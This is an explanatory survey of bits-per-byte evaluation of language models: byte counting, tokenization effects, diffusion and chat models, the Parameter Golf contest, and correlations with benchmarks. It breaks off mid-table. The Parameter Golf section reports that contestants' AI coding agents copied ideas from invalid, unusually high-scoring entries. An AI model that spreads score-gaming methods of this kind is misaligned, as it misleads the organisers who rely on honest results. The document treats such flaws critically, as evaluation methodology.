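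If a document doesn't fit in the window and the evaluator scores only the beginning, the byte count must include only the scored text. Suppose a document has 10,000 bytes, the window covers the first 8,000, and the model needs 6,400 bits for them. The correct score is 6,400/8,000, or 0.80 BPB. Dividing by the full 10,000 bytes would give 0.64. This mistake would lower scores most for models whose tokenizers produce short tokens, because their windows cover the least text.

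Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a set of tests for tokenizers, gives a rule for this case:

bytes counted = original bytes × (decoded bytes scored / decoded bytes in the whole document)

The decoded text is the text the tokenizer produces from its tokens. It can differ from the original, for example because some tokenizers standardise accented characters. If the decoded version of the example document has 9,900 bytes and the model scored 7,920 of them, the formula still counts 8,000 bytes. Tokenizers that alter the text differently are therefore measured against the same original.

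Mistakes at document boundaries can go unnoticed for a long time. In the Parameter Golf contest, an off-by-one error in handling the start-of-document marker distorted scores until about the last week, according to Paudel and Sheshappanavar.

### Tokenizers that lose text

Counting original bytes gives the correct denominator, but the total log loss will still be too low if the tokenizer drops part of the text. Meister found this fault in three of the tokenizers built for *TokEval*. The BPE training program started with only the bytes that occurred in its sample, which for these tokenizers was entirely English, so 32 of the 256 possible byte values never entered the vocabulary. No token contained an opening curly brace, for example. The tokenizers silently deleted any byte that was missing from the vocabulary.

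A model with one of these tokenizers scored 0.371 BPB on computer code. When Meister retrained the same configuration with all 256 bytes, the score was 0.399. The first model looked 7% better because it had skipped part of the test. Meister points in particular to the carriage return, a line-break character that only the retrained model had to predict. It occurred in 3.2% of the sampled test documents and in none of about 10,000 sampled training documents.

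Tokenizers may rewrite text if the change is reversible. One Parameter Golf entrant converted capital letters to lowercase and added special tokens to record where the capitals had been. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises this entry, which kept the byte count of the original text. The contest's rules page, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, required entrants to prove their BPB was correct and warned that miscounting the bytes per token would lead to disqualification.

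### Test text that was in the training data

Even when somebody else trained the model, evaluators can guard against memorised test text by testing on text written after it was trained. The public leaderboard Uncheatable Eval does this with recent material such as news stories, research papers and code.

Fresh text also has drawbacks. Evaluators must change the test as new models appear, and they have to rerun the old models each time because a score on this month's news is not comparable with a score on last year's. A model with later training data has an advantage on recent events even if that data doesn't include the test articles. New web pages may also contain text written by a language model, which is probably easier for other language models to predict than human prose. A good check is to compare the models' ranking on old and new texts of the same type. If a model's lead is much larger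 on the old texts, memorisation is a likely reason.

### One text, many tokenizations

Scoring only one of the token sequences that could produce a text makes BPB slightly too high. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of this error and gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can be a single token, c + ab, ca + b, or c + a + b. The model's real probability for the string is the sum of the probabilities of all four sequences.

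Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.100 to the single token and 0.002 to the other three sequences together. The usual method scores the string at −log2 0.100, or 3.32 bits, while the correct figure is −log2 0.102, or 3.29 bits. Because the usual method leaves out the probability of the other sequences, the probabilities it assigns to all possible texts add up to less than one, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out.

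Cao and Rimell argue in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) that evaluators should sum the probabilities of all of a text's tokenizations, because a score based on one tokenization partly measures how well the tokenizer suits the text. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 sampled tokenizations per document. For their models, which were trained on news, summing lowered perplexity per word by up to 1.9% on English scientific abstracts and by 0.9% on German web pages.

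These percentages overstate the effect on BPB, because perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. In one of the estimates for the abstracts, perplexity falls from 179.20 to 175.87, but the log loss per word falls by less than 0.4%, from 5.189 to 5.170 nats.

Chirkova and colleagues developed a sampling method that works with any tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model. Some of their results, in bits per character:

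| Model and text | One tokenization | Estimated sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, transcribed speeches | 0.9022 | 0.9002 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.6053 | 0.5993 | 0.98% |

For most texts the error is below 0.5%. On Wikipedia, GPT-2 put more than 99.9% of the probability on the usual tokenization for 90% of words, and the exceptions were mostly rare words such as "temnospondyls". But the error doesn't always cancel between models. On the transcribed speeches it was 2.0% for GPT-2 and 0.2% for BLOOM, a larger difference than the 1.1% between Gemma and Mixtral on WikiText-2, so the error is worth estimating when models score close together on unusual text. GPT-2 and BLOOM are small and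 old by present standards, and these figures may not hold for current models.

A related method converts a token model into one that predicts single bytes. This is difficult because a text can break off in the middle of a token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello wor". The tokenizer normally makes " world" a single token, so the model was almost never trained on " wor" followed by "ld". It gives that continuation a probability of only 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for " world" after "Hello" alone.

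Their method collects every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce and that begins with the given text. It adds up the model's probabilities for these sequences, grouped by the byte that comes next, to get the probability of each possible next byte. The method is exact except for the small probability that models assign to sequences the tokenizer never produces. It needs little extra computation because only the last few tokens are uncertain. In their tests, starting at a random point in a text took 0.72 extra tokens of computation on average.

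Hayase and colleagues compared the converted models with the originals:

| Text and model | By token | By character, naive | By character, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, OLMo 2 1B | 0.85 | 6.94 | 0.87 |
| Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.50 | 5.47 | 3.43 |

All figures are in bits per character. The naive method, which tokenizes the unfinished text as it is, fails badly. The converted models come within about 2% of the originals, with differences in both directions. These differences probably come from the sampling, since the token models had to start at a token boundary and the converted ones did not. The close match confirms that ordinary BPB is a good measure of how well a token model predicts bytes.

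### Byte-level, mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

For a model that reads raw bytes, BPB is the loss per token in bits. There is only one way to split the text, so the score has no tokenization error. It is harder to decide what a byte-level model and a token-based one should have in common for a fair comparison.

Context is one such choice. Slagle, in *SpaceByte* (2024), trained models with equal compute and set each model's context length equal to its width. For a byte model, that context covers only about a quarter as much text. Slagle therefore also trained a byte model that could look further back at no extra cost, by means of a sliding attention window:

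| Model | Books | Scientific papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (best tokenizer) | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.508 |
| Bytes | 1.138 | 0.909 | 0.655 |
| Bytes, longer context | 1.089 | 0.818 | 0.560 |
| SpaceByte | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

The longer context closed a third of the gap in BPB on books and nearly two-thirds on papers and code. SpaceByte, which also reads bytes but runs its largest layers only at places such as the start of a word, roughly matched the token model. Comparing the token model with the plain byte model alone would have made reading bytes seem a much greater disadvantage than it has to be.

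The result of a comparison can also depend on whether the models have equal size or equal compute. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that byte models had lower BPB than token models with the same number of parameters, but the token models had lower BPB when training compute was equal. A byte model does several times as much computation on the same text, which helps explain its advantage at equal size. The byte models in the main comparison also had two training aids that the token models lacked. Both kinds of model benefit from these aids, byte models more so, and the equal-size comparison therefore somewhat favors byte models. Models with equal BPB may still differ in skill at tasks such as spelling.

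Wang and colleagues used a hybrid design, in which most layers summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size memory and the rest use ordinary attention. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The same BPB formula works for both designs, because both give a probability to each next token. A mixture-of-experts byte model with 1 billion parameters had lower BPB than an ordinary token model with 3 billion. But model size could mean total or active parameters here, so a fair comparison has to report both.

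BPB can be too low for one variant of mixture-of-experts, in which each expert chooses its tokens from the whole passage instead of each token choosing its experts. The choice can depend on later text, in which case some information about the text being predicted leaks into the prediction.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and can fill in the text in many different orders. The probability of the finished text is a sum over all these orders, which generally requires too much computation to calculate. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) therefore reports upper bounds on the BPC and perplexity of diffusion models, marked with "≤".

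The usual limit comes from the loss that the model minimises in training. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains the calculation. One picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random, hides each token with probability t, and adds up the model's log loss on the hidden tokens. Dividing by t corrects for how many were hidden. The average over many random choices is an upper bound on the model's log loss for the text:

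log loss of the text ≤ average of (1/t) × log loss on the hidden tokens

A text of two tokens shows why this is only a bound. The average above is then the mean log loss over the two possible orders. Suppose the model gives the text a probability of 1/4 when it fills in the left token first, and 1/16 when it fills in the right token first. The log losses are 2 and 4 bits, so the bound is 3 bits. But a model that picks the order at random produces the text with a probability of (1/4 + 1/16)/2, or 5/32, so its actual log loss is 2.68 bits.

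If a fixed rule decides which token to fill in next, there is one route, and its probability can be calculated exactly, as for a left-to-right model. In the example, always starting on the left gives 2 bits. The rule may use only the tokens already filled in, because a receiver decoding the text would not yet know the others. *DUEL* (2026) calculates exact likelihoods for masked diffusion models and compares them with the usual bound.

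The same network can thus have a BPB of 1.5, 1.34 or 1.0 on a two-byte text, depending on how it generates text and how we measure its BPB. If a diffusion model's published bound beats a left-to-right model's score, that is safe evidence that the diffusion model predicts better, because its true score is at least as good as the bound. If the bound is slightly worse than the left-to-right model's score, we can't tell from it which model predicts better.

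### Chat models and closed models

Post-training aims to make a model give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, not to match the probabilities of ordinary text. It shifts probability towards those answers and away from others that are just as common in real writing.

Post-training can make a model a worse compressor even if it makes the model's answers more useful. Suppose that writers continue a sentence in either of two ways equally often. A base model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit. If post-training raises the probability of the preferred continuation to 0.95, the loss is 0.07 bits on that continuation and 4.32 bits on the other, an average of 2.20. Developers also post-train many chat models on text formatted as conversations, so a plain news article is unlike anything in that training data. BPB on ordinary text is therefore a poor way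 to rank chat models, and a base model's BPB is only indirect evidence about the chat model built from it.

For many of the strongest models, evaluators can use only the post-trained version, through the developer's online interface (API). Measuring BPB requires the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. In 2021, Gao and colleagues could still get these probabilities for GPT-3 from OpenAI. By 2025, OpenAI and Google returned log-probabilities only for some models, and only for tokens the model had generated and a few alternatives at each position. Anthropic's API returned none. It did report how many tokens a text contained, and Meister used these counts to work out roughly how Claude's tokenizer splits text, but token counts don't measure how well the model predicts.

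An evaluator could try to get around this by submitting the text up to each token in turn and looking for the real next token in the list of alternatives. If the token is not listed, its probability could be anything from zero to that of the last alternative shown, so the loss has a known minimum but no maximum. The method also takes one request per token, and it still measures a chat model. In practice, BPB can be measured only on models with public weights or by developers testing their own models.

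### Comparing languages

BPB differs across languages partly because scripts need different numbers of bytes per character. *Learning to Learn a Language* lists one byte for the Latin script, two for Arabic, and three for Devanagari (used for Hindi), Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English text with dummy bytes and showed how much the extra bytes alone can lower BPB.

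Bits per character doesn't compare languages fairly either, because a Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter. The Chinese model in the experiment by Hayase and colleagues scored 3.43 bits per character, about four times the English figure. At three bytes per character, that would be about 1.1 BPB, only moderately above the English 0.87. Neither ratio measures how much better the English model is at its language.

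One alternative is to test the model on translations of the same sentences and report the total bits for each sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 0.90 BPB on a 100-byte English sentence and 0.45 BPB on its 250-byte Hindi translation. Judged by BPB, the model looks twice as good at Hindi, but it takes 90 bits to encode the English sentence and 112.5 bits to encode the Hindi one.

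Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, call bits per sentence on parallel text "arguably a fairer comparison" between languages, because the content is the same. They trained models with 54 different tokenizers and tested them on translated sentences in 31 languages. Language accounted for 99.4% of the variation in BPB, so the tokenizer's effect was visible only within each language. The language most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer differed between BPB and bits per sentence, but in both units, languages with less training data were more sensitive.

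Bits per sentence removes the arbitrary effect of the encoding, which is the largest known distortion, but it still isn't a pure measure of skill. A translation can add or drop detail, some languages require the writer to specify things that others leave open, and translated prose may be more predictable than text originally written in the language.

### Parameter Golf

Most of these problems arose in Parameter Golf, a contest scored on BPB that ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 and drew more than 2,000 submissions. Entrants' models had to predict a fixed set of web pages. The code and compressed model together could take up no more than 16 MB, and training could last no more than ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The size limit accounted for the space the model itself needs, which ordinary BPB ignores.

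The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, or 1.057 including an entry that OpenAI accepted after the deadline. Entrants stored the model's weights in six bits instead of eight, which made room for more layers, and enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192. The sliding window lowered the score by 0.032 when it was introduced, about a fifth of the total improvement, without changing the model, so even the valid scores depend partly on how the model is tested.

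Other entrants reported much lower scores, some below 0.1. BPB is a compressed length, so a score is valid if a program could compress the text to that size and a receiver could recover the original. This requires that the probabilities of all possible next symbols add up to at most one and that each prediction depend only on earlier text.

A program that gave a probability of 0.9 to both heads and tails would appear to need 0.15 bits per coin toss, although no code can record fair tosses in less than one bit each. A sum below one only wastes some bits, as the usual method of scoring one tokenization does. An entry by Idan3011 (2026) shows how much the first condition matters. It combined a neural network with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of short sequences. The network scored 1.1478 on its own, and the combination appeared to score 0.3922. Another participant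 found that the n-gram probabilities had not been scaled correctly over the whole vocabulary. After the correction, the combination scored 1.5134, worse than the network alone.

Byte probabilities can also fail to sum to 1 when a program calculates them from token probabilities. Suppose two two-byte tokens start with "t" and have a probability of 0.36 each, and the only other token is "b", with 0.28. Splitting each two-byte token's probability evenly between its bytes would give each byte the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6. The first byte would then be "t" with a probability of 1.2 and "b" with 0.28, which adds up to 1.48. The method of Hayase and colleagues instead adds the probabilities of the two tokens, which gives the correct probability of "t", 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

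Some programs violated the second condition by going through the test text twice. On the second pass they predicted tokens they had already learned from, so an organiser closed such entries. Learning during the test is not itself forbidden. OpenAI highlighted an entry that scored each piece of a document before training on it. A receiver could do the same, because it would already have decoded that piece.

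Paudel and Sheshappanavar write that some of the later techniques, including one behind the best verified scores, adapt the model to the whole test text before scoring it. Taken literally, this would break the second condition. The description may be loose, since OpenAI reports that it judged and reproduced every record, but its accuracy matters to anyone who wants to treat 1.058 as a compression result.

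The rules were hard to enforce. Maio writes in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers retroactively banned stored n-gram counts on 27 March, and that Maio's own entry, which had scored 0.9642, lost its standing that day. Most entrants used AI coding agents, and OpenAI found that when an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea. Hundreds of submissions arrived per day at the busiest times, and OpenAI built an automatic reviewer to flag those needing a human check.

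Invalid scores may also have affected conclusions about which techniques work. Paudel and Sheshappanavar left out 48 submissions below 0.9 BPB because they suspected that test data had leaked into them. Among the 429 remaining submissions below 1.10, those using one form of n-gram model scored 0.080 better on average, the largest advantage of any technique. But a cut-off at 0.9 would not remove an entry like Maio's, and OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores in the full data set. Normalisation errors had produced false gains in n-gram models, so these submissions need to be rerun with checked probabilities before anyone relies on that advantage.

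## Do released models with lower bits per byte score higher on benchmarks?

Models with lower bits per byte (BPB) usually score higher on benchmarks if they range widely in ability and BPB is measured on text that resembles the benchmark tasks. BPB is much less reliable for choosing between two models of similar size. In most studies, part of the correlation between BPB and benchmark scores exists because larger models do better on both.

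Early results were mixed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) plotted BPB on the Pile against accuracy on a broad set of tasks and found an inconsistent relationship, perhaps because only some of the models had trained on the Pile. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) found a high correlation between perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, but in some pairs of models, the one with lower perplexity was less accurate. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but also lower accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%). Both models use GPT-2's tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

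### A study of 31 models

The best-known study is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in three fields. For each field, they also collected text from between June and October 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and measured how well each model predicted it.

| Field | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation |
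|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5, including MMLU (exam questions) and TriviaQA | −0.935 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | 3, including HumanEval | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4, including GSM8K and MATH | −0.953 |

Huang and colleagues used bits per character (BPC), which is almost the same as BPB on these texts. With all three fields averaged, the correlation between BPC and benchmark scores was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as BPC falls. The typical error of the fitted line was 3.1 points. These overall figures cover only the 19 general-purpose models, because the researchers tested the 12 specialised ones only in their own fields.

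Every model had a context of 1,900 tokens. All the benchmark questions fit within that length, so a longer context would have improved a model's BPC but not its benchmark scores.

Four of the benchmarks take the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice. This could account for part of the correlation with BPC, since both measures depend on the probabilities the model assigns to given text. But the correlation was just as strong on benchmarks where the model writes its own answer, such as TriviaQA (−0.951) and the data-science coding test DS-1000 (−0.946).

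Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained base models, since weak models score too close to chance for the differences between their scores to mean much. Their claim also applies only when the text used to measure bits per byte matches the skill being tested.

In the published scores, BPC tracks benchmark results more closely when it is measured on text that matches the benchmark. For the 16 general-purpose models outside Alibaba's Qwen series, the average mathematics score has a correlation of −0.97 with BPC on mathematics papers, but only −0.79 with BPC on web pages. A closer match helps even within a field. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its scores have a correlation of −0.930 with BPC on textbooks, compared with −0.890 on web pages. When models had to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, BPC on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better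 than BPC on either alone.

### Why the Qwen models were left out

The mathematics correlation of −0.953 excludes the three Qwen models. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on the benchmarks, and checked using MIN-K% PROB. For each problem, this method takes the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability and averages their log loss. New text nearly always contains some improbable tokens, so an unusually low average suggests that the model was trained on the problem. The Qwen models had far lower averages than the others on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and even on MATH's test problems.

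The excluded models scored 9 to 15 points above the line fitted to the other models. Including them would weaken the correlation to −0.89, which is still strong. Excluding them is reasonable, but the decision depends on what the method can detect. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored well above the line on two coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suspected that private training data was responsible, but had no reliable way to check and kept the models in.

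It is also unclear how much of Qwen's advantage came from memorisation. Qwen-7B and Yi-6B had the same BPC on mathematics papers, but Qwen scored 43.6 against Yi's 33.6 on SAT-Math, a benchmark where nobody had flagged it for memorisation. Training on thousands of school problems may have made Qwen better at school mathematics in a way that BPC on research papers doesn't measure.

### Pooling models of different sizes

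The main weakness of such studies is that the models differ in size, training data and tokenizer all at once. Larger models generally have lower BPB and also score higher, so the two measures can be strongly correlated even if BPB is useless for comparing models of the same size. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Parameters | BPB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 1.00 | 30 |
| B | 1 billion | 0.98 | 28 |
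| C | 8 billion | 0.85 | 50 |
| D | 8 billion | 0.83 | 48 |
| E | 70 billion | 0.70 | 70 |
| F | 70 billion | 0.68 | 68 |

The correlation between BPB and benchmark score across all six models is −0.99, and a straight line predicts their scores with a typical error of only 2.3 points. But in every pair of equal size, including the two 70-billion-parameter models, the model with the lower BPB scores lower.

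Huang and colleagues published the BPC and scores of every model, so one can check how far this applies to the real data. The table below gives correlations calculated from those figures. The second row uses the logarithm of each model's total parameter count instead of BPC, and the last two rows use only models of similar size. The mathematics column leaves out Qwen.

| Correlation with average score | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics |
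|---|---|---|---|
| BPC, all models | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Parameter count, all models | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| BPC, models up to 7 billion | −0.81 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| BPC, models of about 50–72 billion | −0.31 | −0.59 | −0.88 |

On knowledge benchmarks, parameter count alone predicts scores about as well as BPC does, so the pooled correlation is weak evidence that BPC measures anything beyond size. Among the smaller models, removing Mistral 7B weakens the correlation from −0.81 to −0.67.

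Size cannot explain the result for coding and mathematics. Some of these models were specialised for code or mathematics and others were not, so models of equal size differed greatly in both BPC and skill. DeepSeek-Math, with 7 billion parameters, scored 49.4 in mathematics, while Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 40.4. DeepSeek-Math also had the lower BPC on mathematics papers (0.420 against 0.429).

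The weak correlations among the largest models warrant some caution because there are only five or six such models, and their knowledge scores all lie between 61.0 and 63.2. Differences that small could easily come from the wording of the prompts, and no measure could predict them well.

A small difference in BPC does not reliably predict which of two models will score higher. On the line fitted to the knowledge scores, a BPC lower by 0.01 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points higher, while the typical error for a single model is 1.9 points. If the errors of two models are independent and follow a bell curve, a model whose BPC is 0.01 lower than the other's would score higher about 70% of the time. For a gap of 0.006, like the one between Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2, the figure would be about 62%. Both percentages are probably too high for models of equal size, because the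 slope of the line comes from the pooled data.

When models of different sizes are pooled, the correlation between BPB and benchmark scores comes partly from size. That doesn't matter for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar model's ability, but it matters a great deal to a developer choosing between two tokenizers or two training mixtures for a model of fixed size. Pooling also inflated Tao and colleagues' correlation of 0.989 between two measures of loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo found only a weak link between BPB and benchmark scores when the tokenizer alone varied.

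### A line or a curve?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and OpenCoder. At first, they found no clear correlation between BPC and average scores on the three Python benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used.

Xuyang and colleagues suspected a problem with the benchmark scores. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to pretraining, which raises a base model's scores. Other base models can solve a problem but present the answer in a form that the grading software can't read. The researchers therefore briefly trained every model further on the same 4,995 examples, a step they call format annealing. They stopped when no more than 1% of a model's answers on a separate test were empty. For StarCoder2-3B, the number of empty answers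 fell from 136 to 1. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores no longer describe the original base models.

They also broadened the test to include writing, repairing and explaining code and predicting what it does, in several programming languages. For BPC, they collected 17 million characters from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, of which 41% was Python. The relationship they found has the form

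log(score) = a − b × BPC

with a correlation of −0.956. On this curve, each equal drop in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor. If a drop of 0.05 raised the score by a quarter, to take an invented figure, successive drops would take a model from 20 to 25, 31 and 39. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues saw only a stretch of the curve that happens to look straight.

There is little evidence that a curve fits better than a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the line, but the curve's error seems to be in the logarithm of the score and the line's in the score itself, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. In the coding data of Huang and colleagues, taking the logarithm of the scores only changes the correlation from −0.937 to −0.940, so a line and a curve fit those data about equally well. The curve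 also cannot hold for very strong models, because it would eventually predict scores above 100%.

The fit was worse for individual tasks than for the average. It was poor for the database language SQL, and most of the models had probably seen much less SQL than Python. On McEval, a test covering many programming languages, BPC and scores were hardly related. Some Qwen models got single-digit scores there because they kept writing repetitive nonsense after their answers, a fault that BPC on ordinary code would not reveal. Xuyang and colleagues accept that BPC is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding score. The models they tested also vary widely in size, so their main correlation has the same pooling problem.

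### Choosing training data

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, put these correlations to practical use. Their idea is that if models that predict a certain website well also tend to do well on a benchmark, text from that website may be good training data for it. They measured the BPB of 90 public models, with 33 million to 9 billion parameters, on pages from 9,841 web domains. They then gave each domain a score:

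domain score = Σ sign(error of k − error of l) × (rank of k − rank of l)

The sum runs over all pairs of models k and l. A model's error is its benchmark error, and its rank is its position when the models are ordered from lowest to highest BPB on that domain. The score is high if the model with the higher error usually also has the higher BPB. Using ranks keeps a few models with extreme losses from dominating the result.

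To build a training set, they took all the text from the highest-scoring domain, then from the next, and so on until they had enough. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like the selected ones. The choices are not always intuitive. For example, the top ten domains for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, included the websites of opticians and children's hospitals.

Thrush and colleagues tested the method by training new models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each. Across eight benchmarks, the method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven ways of selecting data, compared with 3.75 for no selection. The best existing filter, which was hand-built, did slightly better at 1.375, but only when someone also picked the right language for each benchmark.

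They then announced a larger experiment before running it, so that they could not hide a bad result. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat the hand-built filter on raw web text, and its advantage grew with model size. The method did not help on text that others had already filtered heavily. The domain scores were an early sign of this, because nearly all the domains in the filtered text scored about the same.

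These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because Thrush and colleagues used the correlations to choose training data and the resulting models improved. The pooling problem also affects this method less, because differences in model size raise the scores of all domains and the method uses only the order of the domains. Size could still distort that order if large models have a bigger advantage on some websites than on others.

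The choice of text can matter little when models vary as much as these do. When Thrush and colleagues predicted the ranking of held-out models, average BPB over all the domains explained 75% to 92% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Selecting the best domains for each benchmark raised this only to 78% to 93%. Many of the 90 models were partly trained versions of a single model, Pythia, and BPB on almost any text can distinguish an early version from a finished one. The predictions were worse for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi.

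### Newer models

The overall correlation has held up on recent models. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured the BPB of 80 base models on text published in July 2026 and compared the results with MMLU scores. The rank correlation between BPB on scientific papers and code and MMLU accuracy was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). On all the text, including news and fiction, it was −0.871.

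The models had between 0.1 and 36 billion parameters, and size again accounts for much of the pattern. Converted to BPB, the curve that Tan and colleagues fitted is

BPB = 0.426 + 0.256 / P^0.290

where P is the number of parameters in billions. This formula explains 91.5% of the variation in BPB between the models, although it takes no account of their data, tokenizer, design or age. Anything else that improves with size would therefore also correlate strongly with BPB. Tan and colleagues don't report how well parameter count alone predicts MMLU accuracy, which is the comparison one would need to see what BPB adds.

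The BPB ranking of similarly sized models can depend on the text. Gemma 4 31B has a lower BPB than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B on news (0.597 against 0.660) but a higher one on mathematics papers (0.478 against 0.462).

*Information Capacity* (2025) compares models that are closer in size, with 7 to 12 billion active parameters. It measures how well a model compresses text relative to the computation it needs. The link between this measure and scores on MMLU, an English benchmark, was much stronger for English text than for Chinese text or code. Three models ranked in the same order on Chinese text as on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where Qwen3 8B scored 83.4, Gemma 3 12B 61.1 and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0.

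Two models with nearly equal BPB can still have very different benchmark scores. In the data of Tan and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 8B have 0.386 and 0.387 BPB on Python code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *Information Capacity* lists scores of 25.7 for Gemma and 61.6 for Ministral. Ministral's score is so high for its size that it probably comes from a version its developer trained further to reason through problems step by step, whereas the BPB figures are for the base models.

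## Can two models with the same bits per byte differ in ability?

Two models can have the same bits per byte (BPB) and very different benchmark scores. BPB depends only on the probability a model gives to the actual text. Answering a question correctly usually depends on giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and BPB doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong answers. In experiments, models with the same BPB have similar scores when they share training data and a tokenizer. Their scores differ much more when their training data differs, or when one model reads bytes and the other reads tokens.

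### The three parts of an answer's cost

Many benchmarks offer a fixed set of answers to each question. The evaluator gives the model the question, calculates the probability of each answer, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the number of bits that the model needs for the correct answer into three terms:

- The format term is −log2 of the probability that the model responds with any of the offered answers.
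- The decision term is −log2 of the probability that it picks the correct answer, given that it responds with one of those offered.
- The rendering term is −log2 of the probability that it uses the exact wording of the reference answer, given that it picks the correct one.

Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the offered answers, so the format and rendering terms don't affect it. In the invented example below, each answer has only one possible wording, so the rendering term is zero.

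| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Format term | 2.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Decision term | 1.00 bit | 2.00 bits |
| Total | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Model's choice | correct | wrong |

Both models have the same answer BPB, the bits per byte on the reference answer alone, given the question. Model B is better at predicting the kind of answer the question calls for, but worse at distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones.

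The rendering term matters when many texts count as the same answer. Thousands of different programs can pass the same tests, and a mathematics problem can have many correct solutions that end in the same number. Suppose two models each give a total probability of 0.8 to programs that pass, but one favours short variable names and the other long ones. If the reference program has long names, the second model gets a lower BPB, though both solve the problem equally often. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can both measure only success at the task and be optimised only by the true distribution of texts, because the first requires rating these two models equally and the second requires rating them differently.

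Something similar can happen at every token of an ordinary sentence. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) use the example "Where's my tiramisu?", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into seven tokens covering 20 bytes. Two imaginary models give each correct token a probability of 0.4, so both need about 9.25 bits (7 × 1.32), or 0.46 BPB. One spreads the remaining 0.6 over several alternatives, none above 0.35, and therefore ranks the correct token first every time. The other puts 0.5 on a single wrong token at each position, so its top choices spell "There'd be calzone!" and it never ranks the correct token first.

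A low enough loss limits how much two models can differ in how often they rank the correct token first. If the correct token is not a model's first choice, the model gave it a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least one bit. A model with an average loss of 0.3 bits per token therefore ranks the correct token first at least 70% of the time. But losses on ordinary prose are much higher. Gemma 3 27B had a loss of about 2.2 bits per token on WikiText-2, which is too high for this argument to guarantee anything about its rankings.

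### Changing only the tokenizer

The mechanism shows that models with the same BPB can differ in accuracy, but not how often they do. To find out, Schaeffer and Koyejo used models that Meister had released for *TokEval*. The models all have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use 85 different tokenizers. Vocabulary size varies with the tokenizer, so the models range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters. For each benchmark, Schaeffer and Koyejo measured BPB on the problems, each followed by its reference answer, and compared it with the benchmark score. For BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair, they measured BPB on the grammatical sentences.

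| Benchmark | Task | Correlation of BPB with score | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar | +0.02 | 0.90 |
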